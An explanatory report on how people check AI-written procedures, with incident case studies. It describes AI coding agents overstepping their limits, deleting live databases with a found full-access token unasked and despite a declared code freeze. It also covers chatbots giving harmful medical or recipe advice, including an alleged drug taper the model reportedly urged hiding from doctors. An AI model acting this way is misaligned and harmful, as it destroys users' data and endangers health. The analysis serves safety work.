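In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues had 125 students check ten solutions to school maths problems. Students who read plain text found the wrong step 66.1% of the time. The rate was 79.3% when the steps appeared one at a time, 80.1% when they were written as simple code, and 85.2% when a diagram linked each number to the calculations that used it. Students didn't take longer with the new layouts. All three layouts also included a colour-coded summary of the problem, so showing one step at a time may not explain all of the 13-point gain.

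Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% at telling sound solutions from faulty ones, better than the average for any layout. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and speed, which looks like a copying mistake, though their separate comparisons with plain text support the benefit.

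Unlike a maths problem, a recipe usually doesn't contain everything needed to check it. A diagram could help a cook see that the brine in step 3 won't fill the eight jars in step 2, but rearranging the text wouldn't show that 4% vinegar is too weak.

The cook needs a source for that. A review page could omit the washing and cooling and show only the vinegar's strength, its proportion to water and the boiling time, each next to the matching line from a tested canning guide. This is still a proposal, but specific prompts have helped in hospitals. ISMP cites a simulation in which nurses doing a second check caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 80% with one that did. People can still miss errors with a source beside them. The pharmacists without AI had the reference image in front of them and still accepted 19% of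 the wrong pills. A short list of values also wouldn't reveal a deleted step unless the page listed the required steps.

Blind recalculation suits dose calculations. In the dipyrone example, the second person would be given the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength on the bottle, but not the wrong answer of 4 ml. Their own result of 0.4 ml would expose the error. The method can't catch a wrong input, so if the model also supplied the dose per kilogram, the checker has to look that up separately. Studies of independent checks and of the effect of seeing the AI's answer first support the method, although they didn't test it on procedures written by a model.

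Another possibility is to show people the arguments for and against a value. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), when the model's guess was wrong, people were more accurate if they had seen its arguments for both possible answers. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

Independent checks take time, and ISMP recommends them only for the tasks where an error would do the most harm. A hospital can identify those tasks with failure mode and effects analysis. A home cook can make a similar check by looking up the vinegar strength in a tested guide before reading the chatbot's recipe.

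## Case reports and incidents

Nobody was hurt in the experiments on checking, but case reports and news stories describe people who were hurt and companies that lost their data. A case can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the people who followed similar advice safely or those who fell ill and never found out why.

### Sodium bromide instead of table salt

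In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. Doctors gave him intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and he stayed for three weeks.

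His blood tests gave an anion gap of −21. Doctors calculate this value by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium (141 − 126 − 36), and it is normally positive, so the negative result suggested that one of the measurements was wrong. The hospital's chloride test had given a falsely high reading because it also reacts to bromide, a related substance. A dedicated test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

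Once he had improved, the man said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for people. He had noticed that the advice was all about cutting sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead. For three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide that he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so some parts of the story are much more certain than others.

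| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| He had bromide poisoning | Laboratory tests and symptoms |
| He used sodium bromide for three months | His own account, which fits the tests |
| He read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride | His own account |
| He used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 | The doctors' inference from the dates |
| The answer was about another use, such as cleaning | The doctors' guess |
| ChatGPT 3.5 could name bromide without a specific health warning | The doctors' own test |

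Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that ChatGPT suggested the patient replace chloride with bromide. It also states that the doctors later asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from the diet, though by their own account they asked what chloride can be replaced with. ChatGPT's reply included bromide and said that context matters, but it didn't ask why they wanted to know.

Without the chat log, nobody can tell where the error occurred, because that depends on how the man worded his question. If he also asked about chloride in general, the answer may have been true, and the error came when he applied it to food. If he asked about his diet, the answer itself was dangerous.

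Bromine sits just below chlorine in the periodic table, and their ions (electrically charged atoms) have the same charge and a similar size, so bromide can sometimes replace chloride in a chemical product. This similarity also makes bromide harmful in the body. According to Live Science, it passes through the chloride channels in nerve cells and disrupts the brain's activity. People usually eat less salt to limit sodium, but sodium bromide still contains sodium, so the swap didn't serve that purpose either.

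Checking the quantities would not have caught this error, because the substance itself was wrong. The earliest check would have been to ask what the substitute was for, as the doctors presume a medical professional would have done. The man could also have looked up sodium bromide before buying it. Doctors have long known that bromide is dangerous. In the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained it, bromide may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions.

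Newer chatbots seem to have stopped making this mistake. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions. None recommended bromide, and Illingworth considers their omissions the bigger problem now. The trial was small and informal, but the studies of medication advice also found that many of the harmful errors were omissions.

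### A recipe bot that accepted bleach

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, which wrote recipes from the ingredients a customer typed in. The NZ Herald reported that the political commentator Liam Hehir entered only water, bleach and ammonia and got a recipe for an "aromatic water mix". Bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* describes other recipes, including "poison bread sandwiches" and a rice dish with bleach.

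This wasn't a single-step error, because no change to the quantities or order could make a safe drink from those three ingredients. The bot should have refused, and the earliest check would have been to compare each ingredient with a list of foods before it wrote the recipe. A list of banned poisons would be weaker, because people can type the same poison under many names. Neither list would catch undercooked chicken, which needs a threshold check on the finished recipe.

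According to Gizmodo, Pak'nSave warned customers in a notice that the recipes "are not reviewed by a human being" and that it did not claim a meal would be suitable to eat. Because the notice appeared on every recipe, it was like a checker that flags everything, and it didn't help customers tell dangerous recipes from safe ones.

PAK'nSAVE retired its recipe bot in March 2025. The company's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), a page it later updated, lists 144,000 visits and about 88,300 unique recipes. The number of procedures a system has written is rarely known, but this total doesn't give an error rate, because the people who published the alarming recipes had gone looking for them and there is no published check of the rest.

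### A plan to stop an epilepsy drug

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping the drug lamotrigine. The New York Times obtained three years of Wan's conversations with ChatGPT, more than 270,000 messages, according to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. ChatGPT had written a schedule that cut the daily dose from 400 mg to zero within weeks. After stopping, Wan asked whether to restart the drug and taper more slowly, and ChatGPT advised staying at zero the next day.

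Doctors said the plan was unsafe and could trigger seizures, according to a summary of the Times story in The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October. No court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes. OpenAI responded that it had withdrawn the model involved and that newer ones are better.

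The advice in Wan's case is on record, unlike the advice in the bromide case, where only the poison is certain. But it is harder to prove that the taper caused Wan's death. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who are taking their medicine, and Wan had sometimes had several seizures a day before the taper.

A program that compared each dose with a maximum would have approved the schedule, because every dose was lower than the one before. To catch the fault, it would need a limit on how fast the dose may fall or a rule against stopping this drug without a doctor. The earliest check would have been a review of the plan by Wan's epilepsy specialist before the first reduction. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to hide the plan from doctors.

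In another lawsuit, described in Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. He had also drunk alcohol. If the allegations are true, the earliest check would have been to look up whether the substances are safe together, because separate limits for each one don't cover the combination.

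### Agents that deleted live databases

Cases of deleted data are easier to reconstruct, because computers record when events happen and the owners usually notice at once. The engineer Alexey Grigorev published a first-hand account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in the newsletter alexeyondata. In February 2026, Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with the coding agent Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform lists the systems it manages in a "state file". The same set-up also ran a course platform with two and a half years of students' work.

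1. Grigorev started on a new computer but had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new systems and stopped the process, then told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent was deleting them, Grigorev copied over the old state file so that it could compare the two sets.
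4. The agent unpacked the old file, which replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent switched to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler".

Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run. Someone who checked the command alone would have found nothing wrong with it, because before step 4 it would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates. But it ran after step 4 and deleted the course platform, its database and the automatic backups.

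Amazon found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, but that explains only the duplicates. The deletion also required the swapped state file and a command that nobody previewed.

Reading Terraform's first plan before the agent carried it out could have caught the error earliest, because the plan listed existing systems as new. A dry run of the last command was the final chance to catch it. Grigorev accepts the blame and adds that Claude had advised keeping the two projects separate, advice Grigorev overruled to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs Terraform commands by hand instead of letting agents run them.

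#### One call with too much access

Two months later, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the event to 24 April 2026 and identifies the agent as Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

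An AI agent deleted a database without being told to. While working on an unrelated problem, it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens that work for only one project. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but a delete command sent by a program took effect immediately.

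PocketOS and Railway describe the backups differently. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the same call also deleted them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered all the data. Both companies have reputations to protect, but they agree on the command and its immediate effect.

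Limiting the token's permissions at creation would have been the earliest check. Running the agent in a container without the token would also have worked. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. A delay like this is especially useful against errors that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the bad step beforehand.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The earliest check would have been to remove the agent's write access to the database during the freeze, which is much stronger protection than telling the agent not to change anything.

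### Why the record is so thin

These cases involve deleted databases more often than bad meals, but that doesn't mean agents are more dangerous than recipes, because some errors are easier to notice and trace than others. A company whose website goes down knows within minutes that something is wrong. Someone with a stomach ache may have eaten several foods that day, and a patient who takes too little of a drug may seem to have a stubborn illness. Harm from an omitted step is even harder to trace.

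The bromide case was recorded as an AI incident only because the man mentioned ChatGPT. Psychiatric Times (2025) wrote that the laboratory results didn't signal bromism until the doctors knew about the exposure, but the journal report suggests that the doctors already suspected it from the blood tests and advice from poison specialists. Blood tests couldn't show that a chatbot was involved, so without his account, his file would describe only someone who had bought sodium bromide on the internet.

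Several things must happen before a case reaches a journal. To use invented figures, if half of the people harmed by a bad procedure see a doctor, a fifth of those mention the chatbot, and one doctor in a hundred writes up the case, then one case in a thousand gets published (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01). Nobody knows the real shares, so multiplying the published cases by a thousand would only give a guess at the total.

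Nobody seems to be collecting the missing numbers. A review of psychiatric harms from chatbots (Psychiatric Times, August 2025) described its own evidence as "necessarily anecdotal" because there had been no systematic monitoring. The AI Incident Database is useful for finding cases, but it relies on submitted reports, so it can't include a bad dose that nobody wrote about. Newsworthy cases are also more likely to get in, which favors a drink made with bleach over an undercooked casserole.

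Even cases that make the news can be hard to verify. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post was gone by the time TechRadar published *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives a plausible cause. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a program that deletes the contents of one can delete files somewhere else. If that was the cause, the earliest check would have been to list where each folder pointed. The developer had little chance of stopping the deletion once it had begun, given the reported rate of 468 files a second.

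Eichenberger and colleagues recommend that clinicians consider AI when asking where patients get their health information. Saving the conversation would also help. Wan's messages show what ChatGPT wrote about each dose, while the doctors in the bromide case had to ask an old model their own question and guess what the patient had been told.
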